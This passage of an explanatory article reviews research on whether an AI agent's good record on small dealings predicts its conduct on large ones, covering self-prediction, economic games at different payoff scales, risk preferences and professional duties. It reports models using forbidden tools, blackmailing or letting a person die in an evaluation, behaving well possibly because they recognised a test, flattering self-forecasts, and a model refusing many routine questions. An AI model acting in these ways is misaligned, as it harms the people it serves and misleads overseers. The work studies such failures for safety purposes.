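In every evaluation but the last, other models' behaviour in the same situation predicted the model's behaviour better than its own behaviour in different situations did. If trade works the same way, the purchasing agent would learn more about its large order from how other suppliers' agents handle large orders than from its own 50 small orders. Direct-experience trust doesn't take those other agents' behaviour into account.

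The last row is the most discouraging for trust models. Nearly all the reliable variation in breaking airline policy was specific to the model, so only the model's own record could have helped predict it, but that record didn't help. Demographic bias also varied mostly by model, and the model's record didn't help predict that either. The small number of conditions may partly explain the airline result, but the bias evaluation had 33 conditions.

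These correlations understate how useful a track record is, because they ignore overall rates. Suppose one agent breaks policy on 80 per cent of difficult requests and another on 5 per cent. Their records would show this difference, which would matter more to a buyer choosing between them than which requests cause the most trouble. A forecast that repeated each agent's past average would be valuable to that buyer, but it would score zero because it predicts the same rate for every condition.

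The scoring also excludes some of the best-behaved models. GPT-5.5, with or without reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning never used a forbidden tool in any of the ten test conditions. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning never broke airline policy. A correlation can't be calculated for a rate that is always zero, so Blandfort and Pawar left out nine such cases. If these models' earlier records were equally clean, the simplest trust model would have predicted their conduct well. However, Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their experiments can't rule out that a model behaved well because it recognised the test (evaluation awareness).

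The experiment was an easy test of the track record in another respect, because the history and the test always came from the same evaluation. It did not test, for example, whether a record of giving in to users predicts the use of forbidden tools. Switching from one academic subject to another may also be a smaller change than going from a 200-dollar order to a 200,000-dollar one.

### Staging a similar situation

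A buyer might stage a trial that resembles the situation it is worried about, instead of relying on ordinary orders. Blandfort and Pawar tested this idea by having GPT-5.5 write new scenarios from a description of each evaluation, then measuring how the other models behaved in them. On average, behaviour in the new scenarios correlated at only 0.14 with behaviour in the original evaluation.

The imitations worked much better, at 0.56, for an evaluation in which a model can blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die to protect its goals. Showing GPT-5.5 the original material reduced the figure to 0.27. The new versions copied the format of an email inbox but rarely recreated the pressure that led models to misbehave. Models behaved well in nearly all the copies of the scenario with a life at stake, although some had let the person die in up to 85 per cent of runs of the original.

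A buyer's trial order could fail in the same way. If it copies the paperwork of a 200,000-dollar order but gives the supplier's agent nothing to gain by cheating, the buyer may learn little about how the agent would behave on the real order.

### Asking an agent how it will behave

Asking an agent how it would behave is easier than testing it in many situations. Psychologists have long compared people's questionnaire answers with what they do, and Blandfort and Pawar's experiment made a similar comparison for AI models. The models' predictions of their own behaviour had a correlation of only 0.04 with what they did. The predictions were consistent when the experimenters repeated the question, but they were mostly wrong. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked better, with a correlation of 0.16.

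Models also predicted their own behaviour too favourably. In evaluations where a high rate means harm, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Every model predicted that it would never use the forbidden tool, which understated the measured rates by an average of 42 points. Some answers got worse when the question was more explicit. One Gemini model predicted that it would take the higher-scoring option in 75 per cent of cases, but its prediction dropped to zero when the question stated that this meant choosing a wrong answer for points. The largest models were not detectably better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behaviour.

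Blandfort and Pawar conclude that these answers reflect a general theory of how AI assistants behave, with a flattering bias. If so, an agent's promise to deliver a large order is weak evidence about that particular agent.

Chang and colleagues asked eight models to rate themselves from 1 to 7 on each principle, and compared the ratings with judged behaviour. Grok 4 gave itself a perfect score for kindness but came sixth in the judged replies, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave itself the lowest score and came third. In the published figures, the correlation between self-rating and judged behaviour is 0.39 for kindness, 0.08 for concern for the natural world and −0.35 for conservatism. Eight models are too few to say much about any one of these correlations, but none of them suggests that a self-rating could replace observation.

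Yost and colleagues found somewhat better agreement with their prompted police officers. Questionnaire scores and scenario choices had correlations between 0.25 and 0.35, close to the limit that Mischel had described for people. Scenario choices also generally predicted results on other tests better than the questionnaire did. For example, agreeableness had a correlation of 0.70 with EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, when measured from scenario choices, and 0.51 when measured by questionnaire. But the "behaviour" in this comparison was a choice between written options, which is still quite different from an agent carrying out a task.

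Even the questionnaire answers can change with the situation. In *PTCBench*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a standard personality questionnaire to four models and two agent frameworks, AutoGen and CAMEL, which supply the code for building agents around a model. Under neutral conditions, repeated tests gave almost the same scores. The experimenters then told the models that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or a workplace, or had just gone through one of six life events, such as divorce or job loss.

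The CAMEL and AutoGen frameworks both ran on GPT-4o-mini, so their results can be compared with those of the model alone. When the experimenters changed the place, GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points on a scale that goes up to 60. CAMEL's scores for conscientiousness and extraversion fell by about 4 to 6 points, and AutoGen's conscientiousness score fell by nearly 20 in several places. The model's answers were therefore much less stable inside AutoGen than on its own, so a personality test of the model that a supplier uses could miss a large effect of the code around it. These agents only answered a questionnaire, so it is unknown whether AutoGen would also handle an order less carefully.

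## Economic games with different stakes and descriptions

Economists can raise the stakes of a game without changing its structure by multiplying every payoff by the same number. They can also keep the options and payoffs the same but describe them differently, which psychologists call framing. Both changes are easy to try on a language model because the money exists only in the prompt, so researchers can multiply the payoffs by a thousand without spending more on them.

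### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) used a version in which two suspects are interrogated. The payoffs are penalties, so a lower number is better. The table gives one player's penalty.

| That player's choice | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
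|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 10 |
| Defect | 0 | 6 |

A player gets a lower penalty by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if both defect for this reason, each gets a penalty of 6, compared with 2 if both had cooperated.

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the share offered. In the ultimatum game, the second player, the responder, can reject the offer, in which case neither player gets anything. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, cite earlier research in which proposers offered around 40 per cent on average and responders often rejected offers below 20 per cent. A responder who cared only about money would instead accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer as little as possible.

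### Why the scale should not matter

Suppose an experimenter multiplies every penalty in the prisoner's dilemma by a scale factor, λ. If the other player cooperates with probability *q*, a player who cooperates can expect a penalty of λ × (2*q* + 10(1 − *q*)), and one who defects can expect λ × 6(1 − *q*). The difference is

extra penalty for cooperating = λ × (4 − 2q)

The bracket is always between 2 and 4, so defecting is better in a single round at every scale. Over several rounds, a player might cooperate now to encourage the other to cooperate later. But λ multiplies the later penalties too, so the best choice is the same at every scale. For the same reason, the purchasing agent's break-even rate is 10/11 for both a 200-dollar order and a 200,000-dollar one.

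This reasoning applies to a player that cares only about its expected penalty. Suppose a player instead dislikes betrayal as much as 3 points of penalty at every scale λ, and thinks the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. In a single round, cooperating adds 3λ points to its expected penalty, so it cooperates when λ is below 1 and defects when λ is above 1. A player with a fixed dislike of betrayal should therefore cooperate less as the penalties grow. Attitudes to risk can also matter when the payoffs are money, since a company that barely notices a loss of 200 dollars may not survive a loss of 200,000.

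In the purchasing agent's problem, one large order among small ones changes a selfish supplier's incentives as well as the scale. When an experimenter multiplies the payoffs in every round of a game by the same factor, the incentives stay the same, so any change in conduct must have another cause, such as how the model handles the numbers.

### One dilemma at ten scales

Han and colleagues ran the dilemma at ten scales from 0.01 to 1,000. In each game, two copies of the same model played ten rounds, a number they knew in advance. Each copy was told to keep its own total penalty low and that it was either cooperative or selfish, but it didn't see which persona the other had been given. The ten scales, five models, five languages, four persona pairings and ten repetitions of each combination made 10,000 games.

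The table shows the share of decisions in which each model cooperated.

| Model | Lowest at any scale | Highest at any scale | Scale 0.01 | Scale 1 | Scale 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.371 | 0.452 | 0.407 | 0.452 | 0.401 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.438 | 0.680 | 0.438 | 0.576 | 0.653 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.682 | 0.872 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.682 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.399 | 0.494 | 0.476 | 0.416 | 0.411 |
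| Grok 4.20 | 0.274 | 0.910 | 0.274 | 0.809 | 0.865 |

For all five models, the differences between scales were larger than chance would plausibly produce. A moral preference for cooperating that stayed equally strong at every scale doesn't explain them either, because GPT and Grok cooperated least at the smallest scale, where cooperating added almost nothing to their penalties. Cooperation rates changed most where the penalties were fractions. Grok cooperated 27 per cent of the time at a scale of 0.01, where the four penalties were 0, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.1, and 82 per cent of the time at 0.25.

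The purchasing agent is considering a thousandfold increase, from 200 to 200,000 dollars. Between scales 1 and 1,000, the effects were smaller than one would expect from the extremes in the table. Cooperation rose by 8 percentage points for GPT and 6 for Grok, fell by 9 for Gemini and 5 for Claude, and hardly changed for Qwen. The ranking of the five models also stayed nearly the same between these scales, whereas between scales 1 and 0.01 Grok went from the most cooperative to the least. But a fall of 9 points would matter to the buyer, because it would take the supplier's agent from 96 per cent to 87, which is below the break-even rate.

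An agent that behaves the same way at a low and a high scale may behave differently at a scale in between. In English, Grok cooperated in almost every round at scales 10 and 1,000, but in only 72 per cent of rounds at scale 100.

Random variation between runs doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Han and colleagues repeated the games for Gemini at four scales, its cooperation rate at each scale changed by at most 0.038, while the rates across scales ranged from 0.694 to 0.872. Gemini's rate at one scale was therefore a good predictor of its rate when the games were repeated at that scale, but a poor predictor of its rate at another.

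The models also reacted differently to the numbers. In six of the ten pairs of models, one tended to cooperate more at the scales where the other cooperated less. Each model's cooperation rate varied by 0.249 on average, but the average rate of all five varied by only 0.154 because opposite movements cancelled out. Blandfort and Pawar found that other models' behaviour in the same situation was usually the best guide to a model's own, but in this game it would often have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

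Han and colleagues also averaged the cooperation rates for each combination of model, language and scale, and calculated how much of the variance between these averages each factor explained. The model accounted for 45 per cent, the scale for 6 per cent, and the interaction between the two for 18 per cent. A model therefore has a general level of cooperation, and it helps to know which model a supplier uses. These shares leave out the variation between individual games and between personas, so they make the models look more predictable than they would be in a single encounter.

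### When "selfish" means cooperative

At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when their prompt described them as selfish than when it described them as cooperative. At the larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative persona. Gemini's cooperation rate was 46 percentage points lower under the cooperative persona than under the selfish one at the two smallest scales, and 22 points higher at the larger scales. Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish persona at every scale.

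Han and colleagues suggest that the story may have confused Qwen and Grok, because a cooperative suspect could be one who stands by a partner or one who helps the interrogator. A model that took the second meaning would betray its partner because it was told to be cooperative. This would explain a consistent reversal, but not why the effect changed direction with the scale in Claude and Gemini. However, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Han and colleagues report separately because Google had labelled it a preview, cooperated far more under the cooperative persona at all ten scales.

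Similar averages can also hide large differences in behaviour. Claude and Qwen cooperated at similar rates overall, 41.5 and 43.5 per cent, but Qwen cooperated 7 per cent of the time under the cooperative persona and 80 per cent under the selfish one. Qwen also cooperated in either all ten rounds or none in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for Claude. After one round, an opponent could therefore make a good guess about Qwen's next nine moves, but a much less reliable one about Claude's.

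### Changing the language

Raising the scale from 0.01 to 2 doubled GPT's cooperation rate in English, from 45 to 90 per cent, but lowered it in French from 75 to 60 per cent. Grok's rate varied by 85.5 percentage points across the ten scales in English and by 38.1 points in Chinese. The overall level of cooperation also depended on the language. At scale 1, Claude cooperated 44 per cent of the time in English, 37 per cent in French and 26 per cent in Vietnamese. An agent's record in English may therefore be a poor basis for predicting how it treats a customer who writes in Vietnamese.

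The Arabic and Chinese results are harder to interpret because of a flaw in the prompts, which Han and colleagues kept so that their experiment would match an earlier one. The prompts in these languages describe the numbers as penalties but tell the model to maximise a reward. If a model treated the numbers as rewards, cooperating would earn it more than defecting whatever the other player did (10 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), so a selfish model would appear cooperative. The flaw is the same at every scale, so it doesn't explain why behaviour changed with the scale within each language.

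### What the ten scales leave open

Three of the five models were the small, cheap versions of their families, and Grok ran without extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to the leading models of 2026. Each model also played only against itself, so a change of scale affected both players, and each could then react to the other. But scale also affected the first move, before either player had anything to react to. Grok's first-round cooperation rate varied by 0.76 across the scales, and Gemini's by 0.37.

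Changing the size of a penalty also changes how it is written. A model receives 0.06 as a different sequence of tokens from 6, and fractions of a point may be rare in its training texts about rewards and penalties. In a small check on Gemini, writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by only about 1 percentage point, while raising the scale from 0.1 to 1 in the same format changed it by about 10 percentage points. This suggests that the number of decimals isn't the cause of the scale effect, at least for this model. The check doesn't separate the size of the numbers from other features of how they are written, and the experiment had no version that described the outcomes in words alone.

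### Dividing 20 rupees or 200,000

In 2011 Steffen Andersen and colleagues published an ultimatum experiment with real money in villages in north-east India, where the researchers could afford very large stakes. The stakes ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, or about 1.6 to 1,600 hours of local wages. As they rose, proposers offered a smaller share, and responders became less likely to reject a low offer.

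Polachek and colleagues gave the same instructions to ten models, added a stake of 200,000 rupees, and also had the models play the dictator game. The prompt mentioned existing savings of 493 rupees in half the runs and no savings in the other half. They ran each combination of game, savings and stake 150 times, so each figure for a model below is based on 300 answers. The table shows the average percentage offered in the ultimatum game by people and by five of the models.

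| Proposer | 20 rupees | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Andersen and colleagues) | 24.2 | 17.4 | 14.4 | 12.1 | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.7 | 44.3 | 42.6 | 41.8 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.8 | 37.0 | 7.8 | 13.5 | 12.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

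(The names are those that Polachek and colleagues use. Their list of technical identifiers gives GPT-5 for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 for Opus 4.1, so it is unclear which versions they tested.)

Only Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, offered a smaller share each time the stakes rose. Polachek and colleagues take this as a sign that it can take the size of the stakes into account. But much of the decline could simply reflect offers that stayed nearly fixed in rupees. One rupee is 5 per cent of 20 rupees, 0.5 per cent of 200 and 0.05 per cent of 2,000, and Gemini's average offer rose only from about 1 rupee out of 20 to about 6 out of 2,000. The villagers, by contrast, raised their average offer from about 5 rupees to about 2,400, while its share of the total halved.

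GPT-5.1 also offered a smaller share as the stakes rose across the four levels the villagers faced, and only its offer at the added fifth stake did not follow this pattern. The human benchmark is uncertain at the villagers' highest stake, 20,000 rupees, because only 24 of them made offers there.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results show the risk of relying on a track record most clearly. In the dictator game, it gave away exactly half of 200 rupees in all 300 runs, so a trustor that had watched those runs would confidently expect it to give 1,000 rupees out of 2,000. It gave exactly 400, again in all 300 runs, and more runs at 200 rupees would not have revealed this change. At 200,000 rupees, it went back to giving half.

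Small additions to the prompt also had large effects. Mentioning the savings lowered ultimatum offers in nine of the ten models, by about 15 percentage points for GPT-4, although prior earnings had made no significant difference to the villagers. The prompt began by asking for a response "as if you are human", and repeating this request at the end raised Opus's offers by about 21 points. The repetition also led Sonnet, whose offers otherwise varied with the stake, to offer exactly 30 per cent in every run.

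Generosity in one game also did not carry over to the other. In the ultimatum game, the proposer has an extra reason to be generous because the responder may reject a low offer. Yet five of the ten models generally gave more in the dictator game, where the receiver has no say. Kimi K1.5 gave away 47 per cent of 200 rupees in the dictator game but offered only 0.5 per cent in the ultimatum game.

### The same dilemma with another story

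Even among people, the description of a game can predict behaviour better than reputation does. In a study published in 2004, Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross called a prisoner's dilemma either the Wall Street Game or the Community Game. People who knew the players had predicted who would cooperate. The name had a large effect on what the players did, but the predictions did not distinguish cooperators from defectors.

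In 2023, Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari ran an early test of how framing affects language models. They presented the same games as, for example, a meeting between two chief executives or a conversation between two friends. The story strongly affected GPT-3.5's choices, while GPT-4's choices depended more on the payoffs.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) used a simulation called MoralSim to test nine models in the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a shared pot that benefits everyone. Each game had a neutral version and three moral ones. In the first moral version, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully. In the second, rival companies decide whether to respect users' privacy, and in the third, they decide whether to make a cleaning product safe for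 the environment.

All nine models cooperated more in the moral versions, with the average rising from 17 to 41 per cent. Models that cooperated more in the neutral versions generally also cooperated more in the moral ones (the published averages have a correlation of 0.89), so a buyer choosing between these models could have learned something from the neutral games. How much each model's cooperation would rise was much harder to predict. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B each cooperated about 20 per cent of the time in the neutral versions, but GPT-4o reached 68 per cent in the moral ones while the other two stayed below 50.

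Most models cooperated most when they had a contract with a business partner. Backmann and colleagues suggest that models may treat partners better than competitors, and note that Lorè and Heydari also found that the relationship between the players mattered. But the scenario also includes a signed promise, which may have had its own effect. A signed promise is arguably more than a new description, since someone who keeps promises has a good reason to act differently after making one. A buyer might get better conduct from a model by putting an order under contract, even if the payoffs stayed the same.

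When Backmann and colleagues paraphrased two of the scenarios for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, cooperation changed by an average of only 1.8 percentage points. An agent can therefore pass a paraphrase test and still behave very differently when the same payoffs are presented as a moral choice. All the models also cooperated less under the threat of elimination, when a low payoff could end the simulation early.

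### A rate or a rule

Studies of the prisoner's dilemma can find very different levels of cooperation in current models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models in four games of this kind. When the models played each game once, all six defected throughout, with or without extended reasoning. The models that Han and colleagues tested, also in 2026, cooperated between 27 and 91 per cent of the time. The two experiments used different models, payoffs, stories and numbers of rounds, so their results don't contradict each other. But a buyer that knew only one of the results would have a very misleading idea of how a model plays the prisoner's dilemma.

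Tewolde and colleagues also changed the rules of the games. In one version, players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators each get a payoff of 2, two defectors each get 1, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. If both players agree to pay the other 2 whenever they defect, defecting against a cooperator earns 3 − 2 = 1, compared with 2 for cooperating. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 + 2 = 2, compared with 1 for defecting. A player who cares only about its own payoff would then always cooperate.

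Contracts of this kind were among the most effective ways to get capable models to cooperate. In their written reasoning, the models usually gave self-interest as at least part of the reason for their choices. They may therefore have been following the same principle throughout, even though their cooperation rate changed with the rules. A buyer dealing with such an agent would learn more by working out what it stands to gain from a large order than by counting its successes on small ones.

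Han and colleagues' results show that this approach has limits. Multiplying all the payoffs by the same number doesn't change the relative gain from defecting rather than cooperating, yet it changed how their models behaved. They conclude that a cooperation rate is a property of the model, language, persona and payoff scale together. The evidence supports this, although differences between models were the largest single source of variation. A rate measured at one scale can help to rank models at nearby scales, but it shouldn't be used to forecast behaviour at an untested scale.

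### What hypothetical money can show

None of these models could win or lose anything, which would be a serious objection if the subjects were people. In 2002 Charles Holt and Susan Laury offered people a choice between safer and riskier gambles, then multiplied the payoffs by 20 or more. As the payoffs rose, people became much more cautious when the money was real but hardly changed when it was hypothetical.

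The objection applies differently to a language model, which doesn't keep the money in either case. A model receives both real and imaginary orders as text. If adding zeros to the amounts in a game changes its behaviour, adding them to an order form could too. But the text of a real order also includes a contract, a delivery address and replies from working tools, while an economic game looks like an exercise. A model may therefore be either more or less fair in business than in a game.

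Models may also recognise the games. Polachek and colleagues published two examples of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about how to divide 20 rupees. Both named the ultimatum game and mentioned what people usually offer. One also called the situation hypothetical and considered whether the experiment was "testing whether participants follow the rational advice given". DeepSeek-R1 chose to offer 5 rupees in the first example and was leaning towards the same amount in the second. These offers may reflect descriptions of such experiments in its training data more than how it would divide a customer's money.

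Such tests are cheap. Han and colleagues spent less than 160 dollars on their whole study, including pilots and failed runs. A supplier could test its agent on hundreds of simulated 200,000-dollar orders, on orders between that size and its usual small ones, and in every language it trades in. A buyer would learn more about how the agent would handle a large order from these results than from another 50 small orders, provided that the agent treated simulated orders as it treats real ones.

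## Whether good conduct at low stakes carries over to high stakes

A buyer that places a 200,000-dollar order because its small orders went well assumes that there were enough small orders to expose any failure rate that matters, and that the failure rate stays the same when the sum grows. The buyer can check the first assumption with arithmetic, but only experiments can show whether an agent behaves differently when more is at stake.

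### What a spotless record rules out

Suppose an agent has completed *n* dealings without a failure. If it fails with probability *p* each time, independently, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Under a statistical approximation called the rule of three, an agent's true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent after 300 dealings without a failure. If a failure costs 10 dollars, the average loss is at most 0.10 dollars a deal, which almost any profit would cover. If a failure costs 100,000 dollars, the average loss could be as high as 1,000 dollars a deal with the same record.

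The length of record a buyer needs therefore depends on how much it can gain or lose. If a success earns *G* and a failure loses *L*, a deal is worthwhile when the failure rate is below G/(G + L), so a record without failures must contain about 3 × (G + L)/G deals. For a deal that earns 100 dollars and can lose 100,000, that is about 3,000. The purchasing agent needs only 32, because at a 10 per cent profit it can tolerate a failure rate of 9 per cent. It has had two failures in 50 orders, so its true failure rate could be as high as 12 per cent, and its record falls slightly short. If large orders fail as often as small ones, a few dozen more successful orders would be enough.

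Requiring a spotless record can exclude good agents. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) includes a calculation for a buyer that tolerates a failure rate of 1 per cent and so requires 299 dealings in a row without a failure. An agent that fails only 0.5 per cent of the time has a 22 per cent chance of passing.

The rule of three also assumes that future cases resemble past ones. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies it to agents that face the same decisions repeatedly. After 150 conversations in a row without a new kind of decision, fewer than 2 per cent of future conversations should contain one. But the count restarts when the mix of tasks changes. For a buyer whose orders have all been small, a large order may be such a change, which would reset the count to zero.

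*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same spotless record can justify very different conclusions in tests of dangerous capabilities. In these tests, a developer starts an agent at each stage of a harmful task and hopes it fails. Suppose the task has four stages and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. The developer wants 97.5 per cent confidence that the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the whole task. The 40 results support this claim for at least 169 further attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

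Both figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption: whatever has happened before, the agent is no more likely to succeed in real use than it was in the test. The test can't show whether this holds. The assumption must hold after any history, not just on average, because a hidden factor could affect many attempts at once. If a factor present in 1 per cent of deployments makes every attempt succeed, a two-stage task succeeds in 1 deployment in 100, whereas independent attempts with the same average success rate would give 1 in 10,000. Similarly, a faulty prompt could make all of a supplier's large orders fail together.

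### Forecasting failures before they happen

A record of successes and failures doesn't show how close each success came to failing. Two requests may both have received safe replies even though one had a 1 in 50 chance of a harmful reply and the other had a 1 in a million chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this chance for each request and used the highest values to forecast failures that had not yet occurred.

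The method converts each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log p). It then takes the ten highest scores in a sample and fits a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for rarer requests than any in the sample. When the method used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value.

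The same method can forecast the effect of different prompts. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about topics such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They forecast the highest probability of a bad answer under any prompt with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for a simpler statistical method. The advantage was smaller when no prompt in the sample had made the model prefer the bad answer, which is when a forecast is most useful. In those cases the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

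A buyer can't easily use this method, because it requires either the model's token probabilities or many replies to the same request. A supplier could use it to check whether a rare customer request or a small change to its prompt might cause a failure. But the forecasts assume that the sample and the future requests come from the same distribution, so a sample of small orders would not be a sound basis for forecasting behaviour on large ones.

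Researchers are now trying to estimate much smaller probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers harmful outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, too rare to find by ordinary sampling. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that even a one-in-a-billion failure could occur many times if a billion people run agents continuously. Such estimates matter to a company that provides a model to millions of customers, but much less to a buyer considering one order, which would be worth placing unless the chance of failure were above 9 per cent.

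### A gamble worth 10 dollars or 10 million

Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether models' risk preferences change with the sum at stake, as well as with rewording. They offered models a gamble with equal chances of paying half its average value or one and a half times that value, so a gamble with an average value of 10 dollars paid either 5 or 15 dollars. They raised the average value in steps to 10 million dollars. At each step they compared the gamble with 41 sure payments, asking about each one 50 times.

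The table shows how far a sure payment could fall below the gamble's average value before the model chose the gamble. Zero means the model chose by average value alone, and a higher figure means more caution.

| Model | Gamble worth 10 dollars | Gamble worth 10 million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
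| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |

Sonnet 5 would accept as little as 9 dollars instead of a gamble worth 10 dollars, and as little as 7.6 million dollars instead of a gamble worth 10 million. Someone who had tested it only at the smaller scale would have expected it to require 9 million. Two smaller open models, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 8B, stayed within 4 per cent of risk-neutral at every scale.

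GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed its answers when the experimenters reworded a small gamble, but it became more cautious as the sums grew. Mikaelson and colleagues don't know why the four leading models became more cautious. The models may have learned the pattern from texts about people, who tend to do the same, or their later training may have taught them to take more care when the consequences are larger.

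All four models changed in the same direction, unlike the effects of scale on cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A trustor with results at several scales could therefore at least have predicted that these models would be more cautious at the next one. But preferring safe payments is different from being honest. If a supplier's agent became more cautious, it might refuse a large order or ask for payment in advance, and the gamble doesn't show whether it would keep the money without delivering.

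### From abstract bets to realistic decisions

In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues varied who would benefit from a gamble worth 10 tokens on average. Five of the nine models were more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves, and the other four did not distinguish between beneficiaries. Kimi K3 treated the gamble as equal to a guaranteed 9.6 tokens when it chose for itself, but 7.8 when it chose for a person. Claude Opus 5's figures were 9.1 and 8.0.

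The experimenters then gave the tokens a consequence. Tokens for a person were worth 10 dollars each, while tokens for an AI brought it more computing power or stronger steering towards helpful behaviour. Eight of the nine models, all except GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to at least one of these consequences, nearly always by becoming more cautious. The experimenters were testing whether describing a consequence changes the choice. They did not try to convince the models that the consequences would follow, and they don't claim that the models took the choices as real.

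They also used 13 realistic scenarios. In one, the model manages a teachers' pension fund and chooses between a sure annual return and an equal chance of 12 or 2 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly cautious in this scenario and close to neutral in the others. Claude Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of the 13. In one reply about the pension fund, it acknowledged that the gamble had the higher average return, but argued that a shortfall would hurt people who could not make up the loss.

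Opus 5 was also cautious about its own independence. In one scenario, it could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. It chose the 14, writing that "trust should be extended incrementally based on demonstrated track record". Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may not reveal what caused a choice.

They estimated how each model would treat a bare gamble of the same size and spread, to separate the effect of the story from that of the numbers. For the latest Sonnet, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models, the story made a noticeable difference in at most one of 21 settings, compared with between 5 and 13 for their predecessors. This should make the newer models' choices easier to predict from a simple test, provided that the test includes sums of the right size. But the newer models may also miss legal or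 ethical reasons for caution, because they more often ignored the story and compared averages.

A newer version can also refuse questions that the older one answered. Opus 5 answered every question, but Opus 5.5 refused so many that the experimenters left it out of their main comparison. On the question about independence, it refused 89 per cent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 per cent when the sure option did. A buyer could not have predicted these refusals from seeing Opus 5 handle hundreds of such decisions.

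### Professional duties at low and high stakes

In *ContextAdapt*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2026) tested conduct more directly. They took rules on honesty, confidentiality and autonomy from professional standards in medicine, law, finance and national security, then asked 12 models what to do in situations where the rules apply. Some situations had a low-stakes and a high-stakes version. Because a serious enough danger can justify breaking confidentiality, they designed each pair to have the same correct action in both versions.

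Three of the 12 models also judged all the answers, without being told which model had written each one. On average, the models scored 93.7 per cent at high stakes and 83.4 per cent at low stakes. If a supplier's delivery rates followed these averages, a buyer relying on small orders would trust the supplier too little, rather than too much as it fears. It would expect to lose about 16,500 dollars on the 200,000-dollar order and turn it down, when it should expect to gain about 6,100 dollars.

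Some differences between low and high stakes were much larger than the average. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi compared the two for each of 144 combinations of model, profession and value. Scores differed by more than 20 percentage points in 43 of them, and the models did better at high stakes in 38 of those and worse in 5.

Models did better on medical honesty when the stakes were high, but worse on medical confidentiality. Llama 3.1 70B gave the right answer about honesty 100 per cent of the time when a patient faced serious consequences, but only 8.8 per cent when the consequences seemed minor, although the duty to tell the patient was the same. On confidentiality, 10 of the 12 models did worse at high stakes, with Gemma 3 27B falling from 92.5 per cent right answers to 30.0 per cent.

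Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suggest that models become more likely to disclose information as the situation becomes more serious, which would explain why their honesty scores rise and their confidentiality scores fall. A hospital that had seen Gemma keep minor secrets reliably would be badly mistaken to trust it with serious ones. But if the hospital knew about this tendency, it could predict both changes better than it could from Gemma's past success rate at each duty.

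The judging models often disagreed about individual answers, but each on its own found an overall gap of between 9 and 11 points. The gap was much larger for secrets owed to national security institutions, but that result is less reliable. The combined judgement put the models at 88.2 per cent at high stakes and 9.9 per cent at low stakes, while one of the three judges found almost no difference. No professional from any of the four fields checked the scenarios, and the models only recommended actions.

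### When an agent should behave differently

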